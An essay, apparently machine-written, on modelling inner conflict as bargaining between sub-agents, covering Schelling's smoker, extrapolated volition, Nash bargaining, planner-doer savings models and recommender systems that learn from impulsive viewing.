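# Inner conflict as bargaining between sub-agents, and whether it can tell us what a divided person wants

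## What it means to treat one person as several bargainers

In a multiple-self model, the modeller divides one person into parts, called sub-agents, and gives them different preferences. Economists build these models to explain why people save less than they mean to and break their resolutions. Philosophers build them to work out what somebody should do when she cannot decide which moral theory is true. In some models the sub-agents manage or outwit one another, and in others they bargain. Bargaining is especially appealing because economists have a well-developed theory of fair bargains between people. If that theory also applied to the parts of a person, someone who wanted to help that person could use it to determine what she wants as a whole.

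In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Schelling (1980) described a smoker who destroys his cigarettes in disgust, resolves never to buy another, and a few hours later is looking for an open shop. Suppose that last week a woman who smokes and wants to have quit made a friend promise to refuse her a cigarette however hard she begged. Tonight she begs, and says she releases the friend from the promise. What should the friend do, if the friend's only aim is to serve her?

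Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described the difficulty as deciding "which side we are on". He thought most bystanders find the everyday cases easy and side with the self who made the resolution, but he did not turn this into a rule. A girl who starves herself to be thin also has a resolute self and a hungry one, and our usual sympathy for abstinence is harder to justify there. Some attempts to quit smoking may be so sure to fail that the smoker would do better to stop trying. Schelling also noticed a bias in his own position, since he wrote about getting out of bed only when he was awake, and the self that might prefer to stay there was not represented.

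Wanting different things at different times is no conflict in itself. A traveller who expects to feel like watching the late film books a hotel room with a television. Another traveller, with exactly the same expectation, asks for a room without one. In Schelling's account the first traveller has something like an overall manager, who looks ahead over changing moods and treats them evenhandedly. The second has no such manager, only selves who take turns in command and who care what happens during each other's turns. The friend therefore cannot settle the matter by asking to speak to whoever is in charge. (Whether the selves really exist is another matter. Schelling claimed only that people act as if they did.)

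### Selves, motives and moral theories

On this account, the smoker's sub-agents are the same woman at different times. At breakfast she prefers not to smoke at nine that evening, but at nine she prefers to smoke, though she has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency. Schelling thought the old saying that the spirit is willing but the flesh is weak obscures it, because spirit and flesh often alternate.

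Conflicting motives sometimes occur together. A smoker holding a packet of cigarettes may feel the craving and the fear of lung cancer at the same moment, and a modeller can then treat the two motives as sub-agents with opposed preferences about one cigarette.

When a person is unsure what is right, the bargainers can be moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Kira, who has to order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% of her credence, or degree of belief, to a utilitarian view on which only human welfare counts. She gives another 30% to a version that also counts animals such as pigs, 10% to a version that counts clams too, and 20% to an absolute prohibition on eating pork. They advise her to act as if these views had delegates in an internal parliament, in numbers proportional to her credence in each.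 Philosophers call this kind of model a moral parliament.

Of these sub-agents, the selves of one person at different times come closest to being able to negotiate. The smoker at breakfast can throw out the cigarettes or arrange to pay a fine if she lapses, and the smoker at nine can comply or find a way around it. These choices have consequences, and each self can anticipate the other's. But the two are never present together, so they are more like players who move in turn than parties at a negotiating table. The later self can't answer the earlier one's offer with a counter-offer.

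Motives that are active at the same time are both present, but a craving cannot remember past agreements or promise anything, so "negotiation" between them usually means that one person is making up her mind. Dissociative identity disorder, once known as multiple personality, may be the exception. Metapsychology's review of *Divided Minds and Successive Selves*, a book by the philosopher Jennifer Radden, describes the selves in such a case as separate agents, far more diverse than anything in an ordinary mind. That difference is a reason not to interpret ordinary ambivalence in the same way.

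A moral theory is a set of claims, so it cannot negotiate. The philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical" and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The modeller therefore has to stipulate what each theory in Kira's head stands to lose, whereas an observer of two people bargaining can often find this out.

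### Extrapolated volition

The friend is looking for what is called a person's extrapolated volition, which is what that person would want if she knew more, reasoned better and were more the person she wishes to be. The idea in this form comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was looking for a goal that a very powerful AI could safely pursue on humanity's behalf. Most of his proposal concerns agreement between people, but it rests on an account of what a single person wants, which can be considered separately.

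In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his "volition". Giving him the box he asked for would not help him. Fred could get from his decision to his volition by knowing more or by thinking longer. A week's reflection, for example, might show him a simpler way to reach a banana than the contraption of ropes and sticks he now has in mind.

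Neither helps the smoker much, because she has read the warnings on the packet and has been thinking about the question for years. If she were merely misinformed about tobacco, her case would be the same as Fred's, and the friend could correct her with a fact. Her case therefore depends entirely on the remaining clause, about being more the person she wishes to be.

Yudkowsky illustrates that clause with a darker story. Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of hatred, a hope that would deepen as he matured. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his former plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. The general principle is that a person's volition should include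 only the desires she would want it to include. We have to settle whether Fred wants a desire included before we ask what his volition favours.

He has three measures of how far such an extrapolation can be relied on, which he calls ad hoc:

- Spread is the degree to which the result is unpredictable, so that several different volitions remain probable.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. His example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he did not.
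- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

The smoker fits the description of muddle fairly well, because she will regret the cigarette if she smokes it but resent being refused it.

When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants his AI to leave the question open or call a programmer rather than guess. A doubtful extrapolation should also count for more as a warning against doing something than as an instruction to do it. When readers asked how the procedure would force people's volitions to cohere, he answered that it would not, and that "nothing" is a possible answer to the question of what humanity wants. Forcing an answer would mean computing something other than what humanity wants. He was writing about humanity, but the reasoning does not depend on there being many people.

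He sets a stricter limit for one human being helping another. A friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where the person would readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. This is sensible advice for Fred, but it gives conflicting answers for the smoker, who readily agrees at breakfast and, having heard the argument, still disagrees at nine in the evening.

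### When the wish to be better is itself divided

The case of Fred and Steve is easy because Fred's moral belief, his hope for himself and his predictable regret all count against the killing, and he has no competing ideal of himself as an avenger. It would be harder if he despised his own timidity and had long wished to be a man who settles scores. We could then extrapolate his wishes in two ways. With less hatred, he would look back with horror on the wish to kill, but with less timidity, he might look back with contempt on his hesitation. Each improved Fred would endorse the change that produced him. Predictable regret, which decided the original case, would now count both for and against the killing.

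The same problem arises in ordinary cases like the smoker's. In one mood she wishes she were someone who never thought about cigarettes. In another she is sick of monitoring herself and wishes she were a more easygoing person who could smoke at a party without guilt. Both are wishes about what kind of person to be, so we can't count one as her real self and the other as just a craving. To make her "more the person she wishes to be", the friend must first choose between these wishes.

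Yudkowsky's own first question is which of the two wishes the friend with the cigarettes wants included. Asking her only moves the conflict up a level, because in each mood she will choose the wish that belongs to it. He saw that a person cannot define "wiser" by asking what she would mean by it if she were wiser. His remedy is to start with her present judgment, add knowledge and thought, ask the improved self what wisdom is, and repeat until the answers stop changing. That may work for someone with one starting judgment, but if she has two, nothing guarantees that both series of answers will stop in the same place. When he discusses where humanity's own revisions of the procedure might end, he accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different stable endpoints, and is content so long as life there is good. The friend cannot be so relaxed, because she and her other self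 disagree about which endpoint to choose.

*CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a LessWrong post, argued that people's wishes about who to become diverge more than their practical wishes do, so coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates. The post was about humanity, but the argument applies equally to a woman whose two ideals of herself have less in common than her two opinions about what to do tonight. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, Yudkowsky lists greater self-control among the directions of extrapolation. He adds in brackets that this raises the question of which parts of the self should get to control which others, but does not answer it.

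The same restatement includes a milder case, a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Yudkowsky suggests several ways to help her. One could serve what she would pick from all three at once, serve what she would enjoy most, or let her choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. One could also explain her circular preferences to her and ask what she would like done about them, unless her answer varied wildly with the explanation. These methods are reasonable for pizza, but they fail for the smoker. She would probably enjoy the cigarette most tonight, and letting her choose favors whichever self is in control at the time.

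Bargaining looks attractive if extrapolation produces two answers. Perhaps the friend should then look for terms that both parts of the smoker could accept.

### The tools of bargaining theory

The standard theory of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people, Bill and Jack, who have belongings to trade but no money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash's theory selects the trade in which Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives the pen, the toy and the knife. By the values Nash assigns to the items, this trade leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5.

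Those units are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A modeller gets them from choices between gambles. If Bill is indifferent between a certain outcome and an even chance of a better or a worse one, the utility of the certain outcome is halfway between the utilities of the other two. Utilities form an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so if the numbers *u* represent Bill's preferences, the numbers *au* + *b* do so equally well for any positive *a*. We can still ask whether one swap helps Bill twice as much as another. To tell whether a swap helps Bill more than it helps Jack, we also need a unit comparison, a judgment of how many of Jack's units equal one of Bill's.

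The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that the two could bring about, including by tossing a coin between outcomes. The coin toss makes the set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. The Pareto frontier is the part of the set's edge where neither party can gain unless the other loses. The disagreement point is the outcome if they reach no agreement. For Bill and Jack it is obvious, since each keeps what he owns.

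The Nash solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two parties' utilities under the agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their utilities without one. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give a numerical example that can be adapted to the smoker. Suppose that the disagreement point is zero for both of her sub-agents, that smoking only at weekends would give each a gain of 4, and that smoking every evening would give the health-minded part 2 and the tobacco-loving part 6. The products are 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the weekend plan wins.

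Adding the gains instead of multiplying them would produce a tie at 8, but the more serious objection is that a sum depends on arbitrary units. If the tobacco-loving part's utilities are measured in units a tenth the size, its gains become 40 and 60. The sums are then 44 for the weekend plan and 62 for the evening plan, so smoking every evening clearly wins, though nothing about the woman has changed. The products become 160 and 120, so the weekend plan still ranks first.

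Nash did not simply propose the product, however. He laid down conditions that a reasonable agreement should satisfy and proved that only the product satisfies them all. In the version that Kaczmarek and colleagues give, there are four:

1. Scale invariance: a change in the zero or the unit of anyone's utilities makes no difference to the agreement.
2. Pareto optimality: no feasible alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
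3. Symmetry: parties with the same utilities and the same disagreement point end up with the same utility.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if an outcome they would not have chosen becomes unavailable, they still choose what they would have chosen before.

The proof starts by setting the disagreement point at zero and choosing units so that each party gains exactly 1 at the feasible point with the largest product of gains. No feasible point can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a small step towards it from (1, 1) would also be feasible, by convexity, and would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetrical between the two parties and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If everything in that square were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). Shrinking the square to the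 actual feasible set removes only outcomes the parties would not have chosen, so (1, 1) remains the agreement by the fourth condition. By scale invariance, the result also holds in the original units.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the second condition with a requirement that each party do better than at the disagreement point leads to the same result. This requirement is more natural for a divided person, since it requires only that each part of her gain something.

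The other conditions are harder to apply to sub-agents. Nash justified symmetry by assuming that the two parties are equally skilled at bargaining, and it is hard to say what that could mean for a craving and a fear. Theorists who do not want equal treatment raise each gain to a power, the sub-agent's bargaining weight, before multiplying. Scale invariance means that the friend does not have to measure the smoker's two parts in a common unit, but it also means that a mild craving and a desperate one lead to the same terms, provided they rank the plans and the gambles between them alike. A friend might reasonably feel that desperation should affect the terms.

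The result also depends on the disagreement point. The smoker's parts own nothing, so neither can walk away with its property as Bill can with his book. Suppose that without an agreement she would go on smoking as she does now, which the tobacco-loving part rates at 3 and the other part at 0. The weekend plan then gives the tobacco-loving part a gain of 1 and the other part a gain of 4, for a product of 4. The evening plan gives them gains of 3 and 2, for a product of 6, so it now beats the weekend plan. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party with little to gain from agreement is in the stronger position, and here the tobacco-loving part's advantage comes from the habit she is trying to break. Other bargaining rules exist, but most of them also need a disagreement point.

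### Predicting, advising and defining

A model of this kind can be used to predict what a person will do, to advise her on what to do, or to define what she wants. People easily confuse these uses, partly because Nash, in the founding paper, presents his solution as the gain each party should expect and, a few pages later, as a fair bargain. The expected and fair terms may well coincide for two rational and equally skilled negotiators, but there is no reason to assume that they do within one person.

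*The Resolution Game* (2011), an economics paper about temptation, uses a single model both to predict a person's resolution and to judge it. It explains the resolution as a compromise between two selves and predicts that the further apart their preferences are, the more lenient the resolution will be. That would account for people who resolve to cut down instead of giving up altogether. The paper then evaluates the compromise from the standpoint of a hypothetical impartial self who regards both motives as equally legitimate, and by that standard the person breaks the resolution too often for her own good. So even a correct prediction of the compromise that a smoker's two parts will reach doesn't establish whether the compromise is a good one.

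Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining to advise a person who is unsure what is right, without supposing that moral theories actually bargain in anyone's mind. They treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and they judge the resulting theory by whether its guidance is acceptable. Psychological evidence could hardly confirm or refute a model used this way.

Good advice, though, may not match what the person wants in Yudkowsky's sense. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme abroad and giving it to local soup kitchens. They say she would most value advice that follows from the true moral view. Since she cannot get it, they recommend that she act on her incomplete beliefs by dividing the money in proportion to her credence in each view. But extrapolated volition asks what she would want if she knew more. A better-informed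 Jane might have made up her mind and have no reason to split the money. The division is a sensible response to her uncertainty, but it should not be read as a description of what she wants underneath.

The smoker's conflict might survive any amount of information, which makes her a better candidate for a definition by bargaining but also makes the definition harder to defend. The friend would report that she wants to smoke at weekends if the tobacco-loving part's disagreement utility is set at 0, and every evening if it is set at 3. Anyone who offers the bargain as her volition needs a reason for using one number rather than the other, and that reason must be based on facts about her, not on the convenience of the model.

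## The saver: a planner who manages short-sighted doers

The first formal economic model of a divided person involves no bargaining, so it needs no disagreement point. Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977) tries to explain why people are often glad to lose an option, which is puzzling in standard economics. In an essay for Chicago Booth, Thaler recalls dinner guests who were happy when the cashews disappeared from the table. Perfectly rational guests could have left the nuts alone, but Thaler explains that he and his guests feared they would eat too many if the bowl stayed within reach.

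### One planner and many doers

Shefrin and Thaler divide a person into a planner and a series of doers, one for each period of her life. Each doer cares only about its own period, while the planner cares about them all. When they published the theory in 1981, they compared the conflict between planner and doers to the one between a firm's owners and its managers. They argued that people and firms use the same techniques to contain these conflicts.

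Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives a full formal statement. The doer in period *t* gets utility *Z*ₜ, which depends on how much it spends and how much willpower the planner applies. The planner maximises a weighted sum of the doers' utilities:

*U* = λ(1)*Z*₁ + λ(2)*Z*₂ + … + λ(*T*)*Z*_T

Here *T* is the number of periods and λ(*t*) is the weight the planner gives to period *t*. Total spending cannot exceed what the person has. The planner decides only how much willpower to apply, and each doer then spends whatever maximises its own utility.

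The planner uses willpower, which works rather like guilt, to change a doer's incentives. With enough of it, the doer feels satisfied spending less, but it also gets less enjoyment from what it spends. Because the planner's total is made up of the doers' utilities, this loss of enjoyment lowers her total too.

Her other instrument is a rule that caps spending. A rule can be external, like a pension contribution that her employer deducts before paying her, or a habit, like never spending capital. Shefrin assumes that people keep such habits more or less automatically, so a rule saves willpower. But a rule that is too strict prevents spending that the planner herself would have wanted.

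Suppose a saver has $120,000 to live on for three years, earns no interest, and has a planner who weights the years equally. A doer's utility from spending is the natural logarithm of the amount in thousands of dollars, so each extra thousand adds less than the one before. Thaler and Shefrin did not give a formula for the disutility of using willpower. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it equals the utility the doer forgoes by not spending all the money available to it.

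Left to itself, the first doer spends the whole $120,000 and the other two get nothing. The planner would like each to have $40,000. To achieve this by willpower alone, she must hold the first doer to a third of the original sum and the second to half of what remains. She does better to relax these limits a little. Working backwards from the last year shows that her best policy is to let the first doer spend half of the original sum and the second two-thirds of whatever remains. A locked account that pays out $40,000 a year would give her the equal split without willpower.

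| Method | Spending in each year ($000) | Utility from spending | Cost of willpower | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split by willpower | 40, 40, 40 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Best plan by willpower | 60, 40, 20 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Equal split by locked account | 40, 40, 40 | 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 |

Her planner cares equally about every year, but lets her spending fall from 60 to 40 to 20 in order to use less willpower. An observer who saw only the spending might conclude that she cares less about later years. The example also explains the cashews, since losing access to the money raises the planner's total from 9.7 to 11.1.

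### Why this is not a bargain

Nobody has agreed to the 60–40–20 plan, though it looks like a compromise between present and future. The planner lets the first doer have an extra $20,000 because stopping the doer would not be worth it, much as a firm tolerates some padded expenses when closer supervision would cost more than it saved.

Each doer controls the spending in its own period, and the planner has to work around that. But a doer cannot reject a plan or hold out for a better one. Shefrin says that "future doers have no voice" when the planner weighs a reward today against a later one, and the planner relies on her own estimate of how strongly those doers will feel.

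The model is far from a bargain. If the doers negotiated, the natural disagreement point would be the outcome without a planner, in which the first doer spends everything. The first doer cannot do better than that, so it would refuse any plan that saved a dollar. The later doers would accept almost anything, but they have nothing to offer a doer that cares only about this year. Negotiation would therefore produce no saving unless the modeller stipulated a disagreement point that was worse for the first doer.

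Even the comparison with a firm overstates the doers' bargaining power. A firm's owners must offer a manager terms at least as good as the manager could get elsewhere, because the manager can resign, but a doer has no other job to go to. The planner's total includes the doer's welfare, but the planner considers it only in the way a trustee considers a child's.

### A long-run self who pays for restraint

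In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) turned the idea into a game between one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Both kinds of self enjoy the present in the same way, and differ only in that a short-run self ignores the future. In each period, the long-run self first chooses how much self-control to exert, which makes the present less enjoyable for both, and then the short-run self acts. The long-run self must make this choice again in every period.

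Fudenberg and Levine proved that this game has the same outcome as a problem with a single decision-maker, who maximises the expected value of

Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [*u*(*y*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *C*(*y*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

In the savings problem, *y*ₜ is her wealth in period *t* and *a*ₜ is the share of it that she saves. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, measures her patience. The utility of current spending is *u*, and *C* is the cost of self-control. In their simplest version,

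*C* = γ × (the highest utility available now − the utility she actually gets now)

The three-year example used this cost with γ equal to 1. Over an unlimited future, with logarithmic utility, she saves the same share of her wealth in every period:

*a* = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

If δ is 0.95 and self-control takes no effort, she spends 5% of her wealth each year. If γ is 1, she spends about 9.5%, so the effort of self-control nearly doubles the share she spends even though her patience is the same.

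She can avoid much of this cost by deciding in a place where there is nothing to buy. Fudenberg and Levine imagine her withdrawing the right amount of cash from a bank for an evening at a nightclub. At the club, her short-run self spends all of it, as she intended. If she unexpectedly receives a little more cash there, she spends that too, up to a limit of γ times the amount she brought. If the same sum arrived in her bank account instead, she would save most of it. Shefrin and Thaler had reached a similar result in *The Behavioral Life-Cycle Hypothesis* (1988) by assuming that households keep separate mental accounts and are most tempted to spend current income.

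Unlike the 1981 model, which dealt only with saving, Fudenberg and Levine's yields a prediction about gambling. The economist Matthew Rabin had noticed that many people turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. Under the standard theory, someone who did so at every level of wealth below $350,000 would also, if she had $340,000, turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, a bet hardly anyone would refuse.

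In Fudenberg and Levine's explanation, people judge the small bet against the cash in their pocket and the large one against their wealth. Take a woman with $300 in cash and $300,000 in total. Losing $100 would lower her utility by 0.41, the difference between the logarithms of 300 and 200. Winning $105 would raise it by only 0.35 even if every dollar were worth as much to her as the first, so she declines the small bet. She accepts the large bet because it risks little more than 1% of her wealth for a chance to triple it.

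### Save More Tomorrow

Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi used these ideas to design a savings plan called Save More Tomorrow. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their retirement accounts, and they can leave the plan whenever they like. Joining doesn't change how much today's doer spends. In Fudenberg and Levine's terms, the short-run self is indifferent to a decision that affects only later options, so the long-run self needs almost no self-control to get her way. Because each increase in saving coincides with a pay rise, take-home pay doesn't fall when the saving begins.

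*Save more tomorrow* (2004) reports that 80% of those who joined the plan were still in it after the fourth pay rise, and that their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. These are large changes, but the participants volunteered, and they may have been about to save more anyway. The figures also stop at 40 months, whereas the planner cares about what remains at retirement.

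Employers later began to make such increases the default, so an employee's saving rate rises unless she objects. Many also enrol new employees in the savings plan automatically. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced one or both policies between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. They estimated how much money stayed in the retirement system after people changed jobs, not just how much they contributed, and expressed it as the constant saving rate that would have produced the same sum.

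On this measure, automatic enrolment added 0.6% of income to saving, and automatic increases added another 0.2%. Across the nine firms, the average gain was 0.6% of income, 77% less than the 2.6% that Choi and colleagues got when they applied the assumptions of early research to the same firms. They did not repeat the original experiment, in which people chose to join, so its volunteers' saving may have risen as much as it appeared to. But it would be a mistake to project the jump from 3.5% to 13.6% onto a whole workforce or career.

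Much of the apparent gain disappeared because employees without the automatic policies caught up by raising their own contributions over time. Many employees also refused the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Many left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, about 60% of employees accept the increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed similar rates, the estimated effect of automatic increases rose to 0.9% of income, which is still modest. They also cite the economist Taha Choukhmane, who simulated entire working lives and concluded that automatic enrolment raises average retirement savings only slightly.

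The withdrawals are what a planner-doer theorist would expect. A rule protects the money only while it is in force, and a change of job gives whichever doer is in charge at the time access to a large sum. Some of those doers may have just lost their income and need the money for rent. The catching up is harder for the theory to explain. If impulsive doers were the reason for low saving, employees without a rule should have gone on saving too little. Choukhmane's explanation is that new employees have little reason to contribute while they might still forfeit the employer's share, and that changing a contribution rate is a nuisance, which he values at $250. A sensible planner might put off the change for the same reasons.

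### Does the planner speak for the person?

When Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics, the prize committee noted his influence on policies that "nudge" people into better decisions while leaving them free to choose otherwise (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Richard H. Thaler*, 2017). Anyone who uses the planner-doer model to justify a nudge must assume that the planner's preferences are the person's own and that the doers' preferences are a kind of interference.

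Thaler and Shefrin assume this. They give the planner the utility function of a rational agent, so overspending means spending more than she would choose if restraint had no downside. In *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, the economist Embrey (2019) says that such a theory describes how people decide, and that one can turn it into a theory of how they should decide by stipulating which of the competing criteria they ought to apply. That stipulation may be reasonable, but the model's success in predicting saving is no evidence for it.

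There is still a good argument for siding with the planner. The first doer wants to spend the whole $120,000, but it does not judge that this would be best for the saver's life, because it has no opinion about the second and third years. Only the planner has compared whole lives, so a friend who overrules the doer on the saver's behalf is not rejecting a rival judgment about the same question. The planner also has no selfish interests, since everything she counts as a gain is a gain to some doer. In Schelling's terms, the saver resembles the traveller who looks ahead over her changing moods, and it seems natural to let the part of her that looks ahead decide.

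But someone can take every year into account and still give the years the wrong weights. Suppose money brings the saver twice as much pleasure in the first year, while she is healthy enough to travel. With a perfect rule and no willpower costs, the best plan is then 60–30–30 instead of 40–40–40. To choose between them, the planner has to compare a unit of the first doer's utility with a unit of the third's, and she can't learn how just by looking at her whole life. If she gets the comparison wrong, she will sincerely describe the better plan as overspending.

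The saver's behaviour may not reveal whether she has a planner. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a different model predicts exactly the same responses to unexpected cash. That model has no long-run self, only a succession of selves who each give extra weight to the present. If both models fit her spending, it cannot show that one part of her has authority over the rest.

Shefrin recounts an older dispute that raises a related doubt. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed that when people's tastes depend on what they are used to, their welfare should be judged by their long-run preferences. Robert Pollak objected with an example in which the long-run value of two goods is the product of their quantities. Six of one and four of the other give 24, while four and seven give 28, so the second bundle is better in the long run. But someone used to the first bundle enjoys only the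 amount of each good above half her usual quantity. To her the first bundle is worth 3 × 2 = 6 and the second 1 × 5 = 5, so she would resist the improvement. Pollak also showed that with three or more goods, consistent long-run preferences may not exist. The planner-doer model avoids the problem by giving the planner a complete set of preferences from the start.

The argument that only the planner considers the whole life is also weak because the modeller simply assumes that the doers are short-sighted. Consider a woman of 35 who empties her retirement account to spend a year with her dying father. In the data she appears only as an employee who cashed out on leaving a job, and a planner-doer theorist would probably attribute the withdrawal to a doer. But she may have thought about her old age and decided that she would rather be poorer then than miss that year. If so, she has considered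 her whole life and now disagrees with her earlier plan, and a friend who sided with the plan would need a reason other than that it takes her whole life into account.

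## The app user: a system that learns from impulsive choices

Thaler's dinner guests were glad when he took the cashews away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party where the host does the opposite. He sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, concludes that she loves them and refills it, while she is hoping he will move the bowl out of reach. Companies that run video and social media apps are in a similar position. Their recommender systems, the programs that choose what a person sees next, estimate what she wants mostly from what she clicks and how long she watches.

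The planner who managed the saver's doers knew what each of them was like, but an app company sees only its users' behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading people, not from greed.

### One more video

In the model, a user watches a stream of videos, and two systems in her respond to each one. The impulsive system reacts first. If a video appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective system decides whether she stays. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it makes that decision knowing how the impulsive one will behave. Four numbers describe her situation:

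- *v* is the average value of a video to the reflective system while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time it takes to watch one video.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each video that the reflective system still wants more.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive system.

A visit has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, she gains *v* − *W* from each video. After that the reflective system is done, but she can't leave until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive system. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each of them costs her *W*. Adding the phases gives

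reflective welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the first expression is negative, she does not open the app. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, and the company tries increasingly moreish videos.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos per visit | Reflective welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
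| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees visits triple in length, and then its most engaged user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the reflective system with zero welfare.

Appealing to impulse isn't always bad. Suppose the more moreish videos are also somewhat better, so that *v* is 3 + *p*. As *p* increases, her welfare rises from 4 to a peak of about 4.2 when *p* is 0.29, then falls. Sessions keep getting longer until she is watching nearly eight videos for no net benefit.

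More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content that maximises engagement can be worse for her than the best available for either of two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but give her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been a single short video. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a company that maximises engagement will serve her nearly as well as it could.

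### Different users, identical sessions

The company still has to find out which of these situations it is in. Suppose the user in the table with *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.5 is compared with a second user who has *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.75. Both watch five videos per visit on average, and each session length is as likely for one as for the other, because the two phases have only swapped places. The company therefore couldn't tell these users apart from session lengths alone, however many it recorded, even though reflective welfare is 1 for the first user and 7 for the second.

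Richer records have the same weakness. The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, considers someone who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. She may like such videos and want more, or this one may have caught her eye even though she thinks it a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or not watched it at all because her spouse was talking to her. A recommender that goes by viewing time would treat all these cases the same. Brown takes the general point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that we can't infer a person's preferences from her actions alone. In Brown's example, someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

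Whether someone opens the app can be more informative. Suppose that one evening the two users have something better to do, and *W* rises from 1 to 1.5. The first user's welfare from a visit would now be negative, so she stays away, while the second still opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore recommend looking at how often people come back as well as how long they stay. But this works only if the reflective system controls the decision to open the app. It fails for someone who reaches for her phone whenever she is in a lift. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that a clip embedded in another site can start a session before the user has had a chance to refuse.

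Choices from different menus might reveal even more. In *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a reflective system picks the person's favourite with a fixed probability. Otherwise, an impulsive system picks at random, weighted by how much each item attracts it. Suppose the reflective system chooses 40% of the time and two videos are equally attractive to the impulsive system. She then picks her favourite 70% of the time and the other 30%. With a third equally attractive video on the menu, the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%, so the odds between the first two rise from 7:3 to 3:1. If impulse alone had produced the original split, those odds would have stayed the same.

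If people really do choose in this way, an analyst who observed choices from enough menus could work out how often each system is in charge and what each tends to choose. But the analyst would then have two sets of preferences for one woman, and the data would not show that the more consistent set was the one to serve.

### Time limits and unwanted tweets

People sometimes act in advance to restrain their later impulses, and companies can observe that too. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,938 finished. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Most of this group could not override their limits immediately.

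Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits strict enough to restrict their use and kept them until the end of the study. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is hard to explain if they wanted to spend all that time on their phones.

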